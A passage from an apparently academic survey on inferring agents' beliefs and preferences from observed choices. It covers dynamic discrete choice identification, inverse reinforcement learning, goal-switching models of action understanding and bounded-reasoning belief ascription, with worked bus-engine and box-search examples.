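Putting a date on every sentence partly solves the problem of change. "The can is in B" may be true at noon and false at two, but the truth of "the can is in B at noon" doesn't change. Friedman and Halpern show that once every sentence has a date, update satisfies almost all the requirements of revision. The exception is that update's prior may not compare every pair of runs. In principle, an observer could therefore apply Booth and Nittka's method to dated sentences. The observer would need a separate set of sentences for each moment, and would have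 to infer the agent's beliefs about how the world changes as well as its beliefs about the world.

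## Inferring preferences from choice frequencies

Economists usually have the opposite problem to Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer. They take people's beliefs as known and try to work out what people want. Their main tool is the *dynamic discrete choice model*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and each choice affects the options or payoffs it faces later. A standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine, where older engines cost more to run but replacing one is expensive.

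The data also differ from those in the examples so far, where an agent always did the same thing in the same local state. Economists see an agent's decisions vary in what looks like the same state. Their models explain this by splitting the agent's local state in two. The observer sees one part, $x$, such as the mileage of the bus. Only the agent sees the other part, which consists of a temporary influence $\varepsilon_a$ on the payoff of each action $a$. The observer treats these influences as random noise and infers how much better one action is than the others from how often the agent picks it.

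### From frequencies to values

Let $u_a(x)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in state $x$ before noise, and let $\beta$ be the *discount factor*, which is how much a payoff one period later counts compared with the same payoff now. The total value of the action is

$$v_a(x) = u_a(x) + \beta\, E[V(x') \mid x, a],$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $V(x')$ is the average value of arriving there and choosing well from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest $v_a(x) + \varepsilon_a$.

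The standard assumption is that the noise terms average zero and are independent draws from a distribution called type I extreme value. The probability of each action then follows the *logit* formula:

$$p_a(x) = \frac{e^{v_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{v_b(x)}}, \qquad V(x) = \ln \sum_b e^{v_b(x)}.$$

Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum, and taking logs gives

$$\ln p_a(x) - \ln p_b(x) = v_a(x) - v_b(x).$$

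The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the two actions. If an agent picks one of them 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so that action is worth 1 more in total than the other.

*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) proved that choice probabilities also determine the differences in value for other noise distributions, as long as the observer knows the distribution. This result is called the Hotz–Miller inversion. It usually requires noise that is added to the payoffs and has no upper or lower limit, although *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that the noise doesn't strictly have to be additive. If the noise had a limit, the observer couldn't tell from the frequencies whether an action the agent never picked was slightly too bad to choose or much worse.

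### Subtracting the future

The values $v_a$ include everything the agent expects to happen later, like Brafman and Tennenholtz's local utilities. To find the present payoffs, the observer has to subtract the value of the future, and the frequencies help with this as well. Taking logs of the logit formula gives

$$V(x) = v_a(x) - \ln p_a(x).$$

Being free to choose is therefore worth more than having to take action $a$, and the difference is larger when the agent rarely picks $a$.

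Suppose a bus engine is either new or old. It will be old next month if the owner keeps it and new if the owner replaces it. The owner replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that replacing either kind of engine has a present payoff of 0.

Replacing then has the same total value in both states, because the payoff is the same and so is what follows. The last equation therefore gives

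$$V(\text{new}) - V(\text{old}) = \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 5 \approx 1.61.$$

An owner who keeps an engine gives up the advantage of having a new one next month, which is worth $0.9 \times 1.61 = 1.45$ today. Adding this to the log-odds gives the present payoff of keeping each engine:

| Engine | Log-odds of keeping it | Future value given up | Present payoff of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.20 | 1.45 | 3.65 |
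| Old | 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

This month's payoff is 1.45 higher for keeping an old engine than for replacing it, but the owner still replaces half of the old engines to have new ones next month. An observer who ignored the future would wrongly conclude from this even split that the two choices have the same payoff this month.

Hotz and Miller developed the method because it lets the observer avoid solving the owner's planning problem. Most earlier researchers guessed the payoffs, found the best plan by backward induction, compared it with the data, and started again with another guess. This took too much computation when there were many possible states.

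Hotz and Miller illustrate their method with couples who decide each period whether to be sterilised. A couple that waits may have another child before the next decision. Sterilisation is irreversible, so the value of choosing it next period depends only on how many children the couple has by then. By the equation above, the value of still having the choice next period is the value of choosing sterilisation then, minus the log of the share of couples with that many children who choose it. To explain why a couple with two children waited, an observer therefore needs next period's sterilisation frequencies for couples with two and three children, but none from later periods.

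### What the frequencies leave open

The calculation for the bus owner used four things that the frequencies did not supply: the discount factor, the owner's beliefs about how engines age, the distribution of the noise, and the payoff of replacing an engine. Rust showed in 1994 that models of this kind are generally not *identified*, meaning that different preferences can produce the same choices. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and shows that, for any discount factor, noise distribution and payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. The observer can therefore get these inputs wrong and still fit the data perfectly.

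#### The discount factor

Suppose an agent has two options, and one of them brings a reward of 1 tomorrow. The options are otherwise the same for the future, and the agent picks the one with the reward 73% of the time. Its total advantage is therefore 1, but the observer doesn't know how much of this comes from the reward. Two very different agents fit:

| | Ignores the future | Cares about the future |
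|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 |
| Present gain | 1 | 0.1 |
| Value today of tomorrow's reward | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total advantage | 1 | 1 |
| How often it picks the option | 73% | 73% |
| How often it would without the reward | 73% | 52% |

More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, because they behave identically as long as the reward stays the same. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the general result that a model in which the agent ignores the future can reproduce the choices in any dynamic model.

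#### Beliefs

The agent might also doubt that the reward will come. If its discount factor is 0.9 but it thinks the reward has only a 50% chance of arriving, the reward is worth 0.45 today and the present gain must be 0.55. This agent also picks the option 73% of the time, and would pick it 63% of the time without the reward.

Magnac and Thesmar assume that agents know the true probabilities, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. An agent can't easily learn the results of actions it never takes. They answer that the noise leads other people in the same state to act differently, so an agent can learn by watching them. This works for common decisions such as whether to stay in school, but less well for an agent in an unusual position.

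#### Noise

The noise sets the unit in which the observer measures payoffs. If the noise were twice as large, the same frequencies would imply differences in value twice as large. The inferred preferences also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report Norets and Tang's result that any discount factor could be the right one if the observer knows almost nothing about this shape.

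The standard model also assumes that the noise does not persist from one period to the next. Suppose half of a group of couples have an 80% chance of choosing sterilisation each year, and the other half have a 20% chance. In the first year, 50% of the couples choose it. The couples who remain are mostly from the more reluctant half, so only 32% of them choose it in the second year. An observer who treated all the couples as alike would conclude that sterilisation had become less attractive, although nobody's preferences had changed.

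#### The reference payoff

With $A$ actions and $X$ states there are $AX$ payoffs to find, but only $(A-1)X$ independent frequencies, because the frequencies in each state must add up to 100%. The observer is therefore short of one number per state. For the bus owner, the missing numbers were the payoffs of replacing a new and an old engine, which we set to 0. But perhaps an old engine has less resale value, so replacing it has a payoff of $-1$. Repeating the calculation gives a second model that fits the same frequencies:

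| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a new engine | 0 | 0 |
| Replace an old engine | 0 | $-1$ |
| Keep a new engine | 3.65 | 4.55 |
| Keep an old engine | 1.45 | 1.35 |

Fixing a reference payoff doesn't restrict the behaviour a model can represent, since some payoffs will fit the choice frequencies whichever reference the observer fixes. It does restrict the preferences the model can represent, because the observer has assumed whether the owner loses more by replacing an old engine than a new one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, instead calls it a normalisation that does not restrict those preferences.

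### Measuring how much an agent cares about the future

Most researchers choose a discount factor in advance. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that they usually choose a value between 0.9 and 0.99 per year, but that several recent studies that estimated the factor found values below 0.9. People and firms may therefore be less patient than most researchers assume.

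To estimate the discount factor, an observer can look for something that changes an agent's future payoffs but not its present ones. Abbring and Daljord mention studies of how households and firms adopted green technology when regulations changed their future expenses. In the example with two options, suppose that on some days the reward is 2 instead of 1. The agent that ignores the future still picks the option 73% of the time, while the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 now picks it 87% of the time. The second agent's log-odds rise by 0.9 when the reward rises by 1, so the observer can infer that its discount factor is 0.9.

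Many researchers assumed that this kind of evidence always gives a single answer, but Abbring and Daljord prove that it may not. Suppose that on some days the option also brings an extra 2 tomorrow and costs 2 the day after, whatever the agent does in between. This changes the log-odds by

$$2\beta - 2\beta^2.$$

If the observer sees an increase of 0.32, the discount factor could be 0.2 or 0.8. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 barely cares about either payment, and for an agent with 0.8 the two payments nearly cancel out. Abbring and Daljord show that there are only finitely many solutions if the observer excludes discount factors close to 1. Some problems, including when to replace an engine, have only one solution.

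The assumption that present payoffs stay the same also makes the model testable. In this example, no discount factor could raise the log-odds by more than 0.5, so a larger increase would refute the model. Abbring and Daljord point out that without such an assumption, data on choices and states can't refute the model.

Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions about the shape of the payoffs. For example, an observer who is sure that engines become more expensive to run as they age can reject any discount factor for which the inferred payoffs imply the opposite. Several such assumptions together may leave only one or a few possible discount factors.

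### Predictions that don't require knowing the preferences

An observer who can't identify an agent's preferences may still be able to predict how it would behave in new circumstances. Economists call such predictions *counterfactuals*. A counterfactual is identified if every model that fits the data gives the same prediction.

If the government pays the bus owner a subsidy worth 1 for each engine replaced, both models predict that replacements will rise from 10% to 18% of new engines and from 50% to 67% of old ones. If instead the owner is going to scrap all the buses next month, whatever their condition, the first model predicts that the owner will replace 19% of old engines this month, and the second predicts 9%.

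The payoffs in the two models explain why. In the second model, the owner pays 1 in any month that starts with an old engine and receives 0.9, the discounted value of next month's charge, for keeping an engine. The payment and the charge cancel out as long as keeping an engine means having an old one next month. The subsidy doesn't affect this. But if the owner scraps the buses, the owner still receives the payment for keeping an engine and never faces the charge, so keeping looks better than in the first model.

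Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test for whether a prediction is identified. It often depends only on how states change, which the observer can estimate. The table gives their results for some common cases:

| What changes | Does every model that fits predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Payoffs rise or fall by amounts known in advance | Yes |
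| All payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number | Yes |
| The agent loses an option, and nothing else changes | Yes |
| The payoffs of different actions change by different percentages | No |
| One group gets another group's payoffs for only some of the actions | No |
| The agent gains an option | Only if its payoffs and effects are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Actions lead to different states than before | Only in special cases |

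The first result is consistent with the example of the agent with two options because Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume the observer knows the discount factor. In the example, the observer didn't know it, so the two models gave different predictions even though removing tomorrow's reward changes a payoff by a known amount. If the discount factor is known to be 0.9, removing the reward lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0.1, and the observer can predict a choice probability of 52% without working out the present gain.

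The effect of a percentage change in a payoff is harder to predict because the observer has to know the payoff's original size. A fixed fee for replacing an engine has a known size, but a 10% rise in replacement costs does not if the observer has only assumed what those costs are. In another example from Kalouptsidi and colleagues, firms decide each period whether to be active in a market, and a researcher sets their fixed operating costs to zero because no data are available. This makes firms look more profitable than they are, so the model can match how often they really enter and leave only if its entry costs and its value for the assets of departing firms are too high. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs is then too large in the model, which exaggerates how many firms will enter and leave in response.

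The error can also reverse the predicted direction of an effect. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of how American farmers choose whether to plant crops. One assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. The other estimated those costs from land prices, and the data were inconsistent with the assumption that they were zero. Both models predicted the same response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted changes in opposite directions if replanting crops became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

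Correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions possible. Suppose a researcher can estimate how a firm's profits depend on demand, and the firm can't affect demand. The researcher can then predict how the firm would respond if demand became more volatile, even without knowing its entry costs.

Problems with only one period are also easier because the observer doesn't have to separate present payoffs from future ones, and a change in how states follow one another can't affect the agent's choice. Splitting a dynamic problem into static ones doesn't give this advantage, because the static problems still include the value of future payoffs.

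Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a policy's effect on people's welfare may remain unknown even when its effect on their behaviour is identified. Both effects are identified for a subsidy of a fixed amount.

When the models disagree, an observer can report the range of their predictions. Suppose the bus owner's observer assumes only that replacing an old engine costs between 0 and 1 more than replacing a new one. The observer can then predict that the owner will replace between 9% and 19% of old engines in the month before scrapping the buses. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for calculating such ranges in larger problems and show how mild assumptions can narrow them.

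### The same problem in machine learning

Machine learning researchers call the task of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. One common version assumes that the agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang proves that, with the usual choices of scale, this model is the same as the economists' model with logit noise. Both imply the same choice frequencies, so an observer can't tell from a record of states and actions whether the agent had a private reason for each choice or was choosing at random on purpose. The observer could tell only by learning the agent's private reasons, which would make individual choices predictable if the economists are right.

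The two fields also found the same limit. Suppose the observer knows the discount factor and how states change. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ then produce the same behaviour exactly when some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

$$r_1(x,a) - r_2(x,a) = \Phi(x) - \beta\, E[\Phi(x') \mid x, a]$$

for every state and action. Researchers call $\Phi$ a *potential*. The two models of the bus owner differ in this way. Taking the second model as $r_1$ and the first as $r_2$, the potential is 0 for a new engine and $-1$ for an old one. For example, the rewards for keeping a new engine differ by $0 - 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.9$.

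*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to problems with continuous states and actions, such as steering a vehicle. In these problems too, behaviour gives no information about the rewards for events with zero probability.

*Adversarial* methods are designed to separate the reward from the potential during training. A classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from those of a program that imitates the expert, and the program learns to fool it. The classifier uses a score made up of a reward and a potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and actions have predictable effects, the score equals $\ln p_a(x)$, the log of how often the expert takes each action. Hotz and Miller's method also starts from these frequencies.

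The observer needs further conditions to infer a reward from this score. The reward must depend only on the state, each action must have only one possible result, and the states must be suitably connected. Kang shows that if any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

The first condition can't hold for the bus owner, so the observer can't use it to get a definite answer. If keeping and replacing an engine had the same reward in each state, only the value of having a new engine next month would matter to the choice. That value is the same whether the present engine is new or old, so the owner would replace new and old engines equally often. In the data, the owner replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones.

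Some researchers have responded by trying to recover less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a game in which one player responds to another. Finding the exact reward can be impossible when both players always follow the same policies, so the paper looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even this weaker aim can fail if the observer sees only one pair of policies, because the responding player may behave differently when the other player does something new.

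## Agents whose goals change or whose reasoning is limited

Most of the observers so far assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it draws every conclusion its information supports. When either assumption fails, the agent can act as though it believes something it doesn't.

### A change of goal that looks like a belief

The agent that opens A and then C may have started with {A, B, C} and still think the can could be in B. If it has stopped minding C's stiff lid, so that opening C now takes 1 unit of effort instead of 3, it will try C before B, which takes 2. If we assume that opening C still takes 3, the agent seems to have ruled out B.

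Watching the rest of the search won't show which explanation is right, since the agent opens B last either way. The observer could instead wait until the agent finds A empty, then offer to tell it whether the can is in B for a fee of 0.25. An agent that has ruled out B has no use for the answer, so it declines. An agent that finds B and C equally plausible would open C next, paying 1 if the can is in C and 3 if it is in B, an average of 2. Knowing the answer would let it pay 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. It accepts the offer because the saving of 0.5 is more than the fee.

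The observer could also set up a choice in which beliefs about the can don't matter. If the agent sees that B and C are both empty, and someone offers it the same payment for opening either one, it will pick the one it minds opening less.

| Why the agent opened C second | Buys the tip after finding A empty? | Which empty box it opens for payment |
|---|---|---|
| It had ruled out B | No | B |
| Opening C had become cheaper | Yes | C |

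If the agent buys the tip this late, the observer can also rule out that the agent glimpsed inside B or had a sudden hunch about C, because either would have made the tip useless.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions if the agent starts its next search with the same beliefs as before. An agent that ruled out B will open A first again. An agent that believes {A, B, C} and can open C for 1 will be indifferent between starting with A and starting with C.

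The weakness of these tests is that each one adds a choice at another moment, so the observer has to assume that the agent's preferences didn't change again in between. One compromise is to treat changes in preference as possible but uncommon. An observer who let preferences change freely could explain any behavior, while ruling out changes would mean attributing every change of taste to the agent's beliefs.

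### How readily people infer a change of goal

People seem to make this compromise when they watch something move. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's judgements about animated figures with four models of how an observer might infer a goal. In all four, the figure knows its surroundings and tends to take the shortest route, with some random variation. Beliefs therefore play no part, and the models differ only in the goals they allow:

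- **Fixed goal.** The figure heads for one destination until it gets there.
- **Switching goal.** After each step, there is a probability $\gamma$ that the figure picks a new destination.
- **Subgoal.** The figure has one final destination but may make a stop on the way.
- **Latest movement.** The observer considers only the figure's most recent step.

The latest-movement model is the switching model with $\gamma = 1$. If the figure picks a new goal after every step, its earlier steps give no information about its present goal, so the observer has to infer the goal at each moment separately. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the fixed-goal model.

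To see what $\gamma$ does, suppose that destinations A and B are equally likely at first. The figure takes a step that is nine times as likely if it is going to A, and then one that is four times as likely if it is going to B. An observer who assumes a fixed goal puts the chance of A at 69%, and one who uses only the latest step puts it at 20%. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the figure picks new goals at random, the chance of A just before the second step is

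$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

The second step multiplies the odds of B by four, which makes A and B equally likely.

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments, telling participants that the figures they saw were intelligent aliens. In the first, 16 people watched aliens cross a grid with three marked destinations and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each destination in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

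The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-movement model does almost as well as the switching model in the first experiment, but this is weak evidence that people infer each moment separately. In most of the animations, the latest step pointed to the same destination as the whole path, so the models made similar predictions. Their predictions differed for aliens that walked around the wall when they could have gone through the gap, and then took steps that fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have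 used the gap. The latest-movement model gave the two about equal probabilities.

When one of these aliens then turned clearly towards B, participants changed their minds and chose B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it gave the earlier detour too much weight. The switching model matched participants' judgements in both cases.

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they had to give the same answer for every point on a path. The value of $\gamma$ that best fitted people's answers was 0.65, compared with 0.25 in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking about earlier goals may have encouraged participants to think of goals as changing. An observer therefore can't use a single rate of goal changes from these results in every setting.

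The third experiment reversed the ranking. Some aliens detoured through the same square from several different starting points, and people expected them to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. Baker and colleagues had to extend the switching and latest-movement models before they could make predictions, and these models treated each detour as a change of mind, so they predicted more erratic changes instead of the same detour. The subgoal model treated the detour as part of a lasting plan. Letting the goal switch had helped to explain single journeys, but it did not capture the repeated detour that people used to predict the next journey.

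The correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The experimenters drew the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no real goals against which to check the participants' judgments.

### What earlier choices reveal

Economists who study large populations face a similar problem, because people's tastes can change and nobody else can see them. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) analyse a model in which each person always picks what they most prefer at the time, but their preferences may change in any way between periods. The observer sees only how often people choose each option after each history of earlier choices.

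Past choices matter in this model because they are evidence of how likely each person is to make the same choice again. Suppose half of the voters in a country have a 90% chance of voting Republican in any election, and the other half have a 10% chance. The Republicans get 50% of the vote every time. But of the people who voted Republican last time, 82% will do so again, compared with 18% of the others. An observer who analysed each election separately would see only the 50%, and couldn't distinguish these voters from a population in which everyone tosses a coin.

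Ignoring earlier choices can also make sensible people look irrational. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents choose one of two schools and then arrange after-school care. At both schools they can keep the child at home or pay for a private centre, and one school also runs a cheap programme of its own. At that school 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at the other. Adding an option shouldn't make an existing one more popular if the two groups of parents are alike, but parents who find it hard to have a child at home may prefer the school with more options. Frick and colleagues show that the usual tests of rational choice in a single period are valid only if the observer compares people with the same history.

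An observer also can't tell from the parents' first choice what they would have done at the other school, but a lottery for places can reveal this. Suppose the school with its own programme picks pupils at random and sends the rest to the other school. The parents who lose the lottery wanted the same school as those who win, so their later choices show what the winners would have done without the cheap programme. This works if attending a particular school doesn't itself change the parents' preferences.

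Even if preferences can change in any way, choices can depend on the past only in limited ways. Frick and colleagues imagine two shops with similar customers. Both sell one non-organic and one organic brand of milk, and for one week the second shop also stocks another organic brand. In both shops, 80% of customers buy the non-organic milk that week. The extra brand therefore hasn't drawn customers away from the non-organic milk, so the people who bought non-organic have the same mix of preferences in both shops. If both shops sell only the original two brands the next week, these people must split between the two brands in the same proportions in each shop. A difference would mean that merely seeing the extra brand had affected what people bought later, which the model rules out.

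#### Learning what one likes

Some changes in behaviour that look like changes of taste happen because people learn what they like. Frick and colleagues give a test for this that applies when today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. If people have fixed tastes and are only learning about them, then some of those who choose $x$ when $y$ is available must still choose $x$ over $y$ later.

The reason is that someone who is learning values an option today at the average of what they expect to think of it tomorrow:

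$$u_0(x) = E[u_1(x) \mid \text{what the person knows today}].$$

Suppose everyone who chooses soup over salad on Monday chooses salad over soup on Tuesday. Learning can't explain this if people have correct expectations about what they might learn, because if they were certain to prefer salad on Tuesday, they would already prefer it on Monday.

Learning can still explain a very large shift. Suppose each person who chose soup thought there was a 10% chance they would like it 19 points more than salad, and a 90% chance they would like it 1 point less. On average soup was better by $1.9 - 0.9 = 1$ point, so they were right to choose it, although nine in ten will switch to salad once they learn their tastes.

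The test works only for choices between two options. Suppose people are unsure whether they like spicy food. Curry is worth 3 to those who do and 0 to those who don't, salad is worth 0 to the first group and 3 to the second, and soup is worth 2 to everyone. If both tastes are equally likely, soup is the best choice at first, because curry and salad are each worth 1.5 on average. Once people learn their tastes, nobody will choose soup if all three are available, but half will still choose it if the only alternative is salad.

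The test shows only whether learning could explain the choices, so a population that passes might still have changing tastes. It also requires many people with the same history, so it can't show why one agent opened C before B.

#### Noise and mistakes

Frick and colleagues show that the random noise in dynamic discrete choice models can produce strange preferences about when to decide. Suppose a student has offers from two PhD programmes and can choose before or after visiting them. Waiting has no disadvantages, the programmes start on the same date either way, and the visits might reveal something useful. A student who plans rationally should therefore like waiting at least as much as deciding early. But when the noise is independent for each action and period, these models predict that the student will decide early more than half the time.

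The noise is part of the payoff, so a student with two actions to choose from can pick the one with the better noise. With the usual logit noise and two equally good programmes, this adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the payoff on average. If a payoff one period later counts for 0.9 as much, this bonus is worth 0.62 today for an early decision and 0.56 for a late one, so the student decides early about 52% of the time. Frick and colleagues avoid this preference for early decisions by applying random changes only to what a person consumes, not to the act of postponing a decision.

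The noise is hard to interpret as mistakes because, as Frick and colleagues point out, people in these models count it as a benefit when they plan ahead, and nobody sees their own future mistakes as a benefit. To model an agent that makes mistakes, an observer needs an account of how its reasoning falls short.

### Agents that miss conclusions

Suppose the agent with the boxes finds A empty and reads a reliable note saying that the can is in B only if B's lid has a seal. The agent can see that B has no seal. These facts imply that the can is in C, but an agent that hasn't put them together may still open B because doing so takes less effort. An observer who assumes the agent has worked this out will predict that it opens C. When it opens B instead, the observer may wrongly infer that it doesn't trust the note.

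A set of plausible worlds can't describe this agent. If the agent believes the note and believes that the lid has no seal, both are true in every world in $B(l)$, so the can is in C in all of them. An agent whose beliefs are represented as a set of worlds believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Dennett's way of ascribing beliefs starts with what a rational agent in the same position ought to believe. Jago objects in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that, by this standard, any student who knew the rules of logic and wanted to answer correctly should do very well in a logic exam. Jago proposes two limits on what an observer should ascribe. An agent believes at least what it has judged to be true, and at most what those judgements commit it to.

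Dennett proposes starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed, but Jago argues that no simple measure shows how far to revise. An observer who ascribes only beliefs that require few steps of reasoning can go wrong, because a mathematician may follow a long argument in one field and miss a short one in another. There may also be several ways to reach the same belief, so knowing that an agent holds it doesn't show how much reasoning the agent did.

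Another measure, from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, depends on how deeply a sentence nests expressions such as "for every" and "there is". It allows an agent to make errors about deeply nested sentences, but the agent still recognises every logical truth without these expressions, however long. Jago therefore prefers to ascribe individual sentences to the agent, roughly those it could work out with a given amount of time and memory.

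The observer may also have limited time and memory. *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009) develops a logic for agents with limited resources that reason about one another's beliefs, and shows that these agents can ascribe beliefs incorrectly. When memory and computation are both limited, even unlimited time doesn't guarantee that the ascriptions will become correct.

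For example, suppose an agent knows that it is raining and has two rules, that rain makes the road wet and that rain cancels the match. Its memory can hold only the fact about rain and one conclusion. If it keeps using the rule about the road, it will never believe that the match is off. An observer who knows the fact and both rules, but tries the rule about the match first, will wrongly ascribe that belief to the agent and may do so forever. If the agent and the observer had unlimited memory, each would eventually draw both conclusions and the error would disappear.

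Alechina and colleagues propose including the agent's *reasoning strategy* in the description. In the example, the strategy might be to use whichever rule comes first on a list. An observer who knows the strategy can work out which conclusion the agent draws and which it never reaches. In general, knowing the strategy makes a bounded observer's ascriptions correct in the limit, but they may be wrong before then if the observer reasons more slowly than the agent.

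With this remedy, the observer must also infer the agent's reasoning strategy. The agent might fail to open C because of a belief, a preference or a strategy that hasn't yet led it to combine two facts. To tell whether the agent missed the conclusion or distrusts the note, the observer could point out what the two facts imply without adding new evidence. An agent that had only missed the conclusion would then open C, while one that distrusted the note would still open B.

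### What recent systems hold fixed

Programs that infer mental states also have to assume that some things stay the same. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to infer the beliefs, preferences and destinations of simulated pedestrians, who can visit 24 places in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences, and during each walk has one destination and fixed beliefs about which places are open. All the places are always open, so a pedestrian who thinks one is closed is wrong.

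To infer beliefs, the network compares ten of a pedestrian's walks with five recent ones. If the pedestrian often visits a place but hasn't been there lately, this is evidence that they think it has closed. This inference makes sense in the simulation because preferences never change. But a real person who stopped going to a café might have grown tired of it, and a network trained this way would tend to attribute a false belief to them instead. The agent's choice of C over B is ambiguous in the same way, and assuming fixed preferences resolves the ambiguity by ruling out a change in preferences.

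The network can describe each walk with one set of beliefs and one set of preferences, and an observer can edit either to see how the predicted destination changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a preference for another kind of activity, the predictions shifted to places suited to that activity. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network became less likely to predict a visit there, though the effects were complex.

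The network predicted destinations better than networks that were given only the current walk, or that were given earlier walks but not trained on beliefs and preferences. It performed about as well as a network with the same training that wasn't required to base its predictions on the inferred beliefs and preferences. This requirement therefore made the predictions easier to examine without a large loss of accuracy.

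Doering and colleagues trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which they knew because they had built the simulation. They don't claim that anyone could identify these from behaviour alone. They also assume that beliefs stay fixed during a walk, which excludes a pedestrian who reaches a café, finds it closed and goes somewhere else. They consider belief updates a natural extension.

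*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent's beliefs change within an episode. In its experiment, people watched a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys might be hidden in boxes. People then rated statements about what the player believed at the start or at the current moment. The paper's system used a language model to translate each statement into a formal claim about probabilities, then calculated how well the claim fitted the player's moves.

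The system infers the player's goal, initial beliefs and later beliefs together. It assumes that the player has the same goal throughout and drops any possibility that a new observation rules out. This is similar to the rule for admissible beliefs, but with probabilities attached to the possibilities. The initial belief and what the player saw determine the later beliefs, so the system doesn't need to choose a new belief at every step.

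To keep the number of initial beliefs finite, the system divides probability into a fixed number of equal units and spreads them over the possible states. With three units and three boxes that might hold a key, this gives ten possible initial beliefs. The system can then consider every combination of goal, initial belief and starting state.

In one example, the player walks past other boxes to look in box 3, which makes it more likely that they initially thought the key was there. As they walk away from box 1, it becomes less likely that they consider box 1 a more probable location than box 2. But box 3 is empty, and the player then walks past box 2 to box 1. The system now rates it much more likely that the player currently favours box 1 over box 2, but still infers that they first expected to find the key in box 3. An observer who used only the latest movement would have no reason to distinguish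 the player's initial belief from their current one.

Ying and colleagues report that the system's answers correlated highly with people's ratings for many kinds of statement, including ones about uncertainty and false beliefs. Two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, did not explain the ratings well, and neither did simplified versions of the system. As in the experiments with the aliens, this shows that the system's answers resemble people's judgements, which may themselves be wrong about a player.

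Because the system assumes that the player has one goal throughout, changes of direction can provide evidence about the player's beliefs. When the player finds a box empty and changes direction, the system can explain this by a change of belief. But if the player changes direction after deciding to go for a different gem, the system has to treat the change as noise or revise its estimate of what the player wanted and believed from the start.

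The system also estimates the value of each move with the QMDP approximation, which ignores the value of gathering information. This works when looking in a box is also how the player gets the key, but it would work less well for a player who made a detour only to read a sign.
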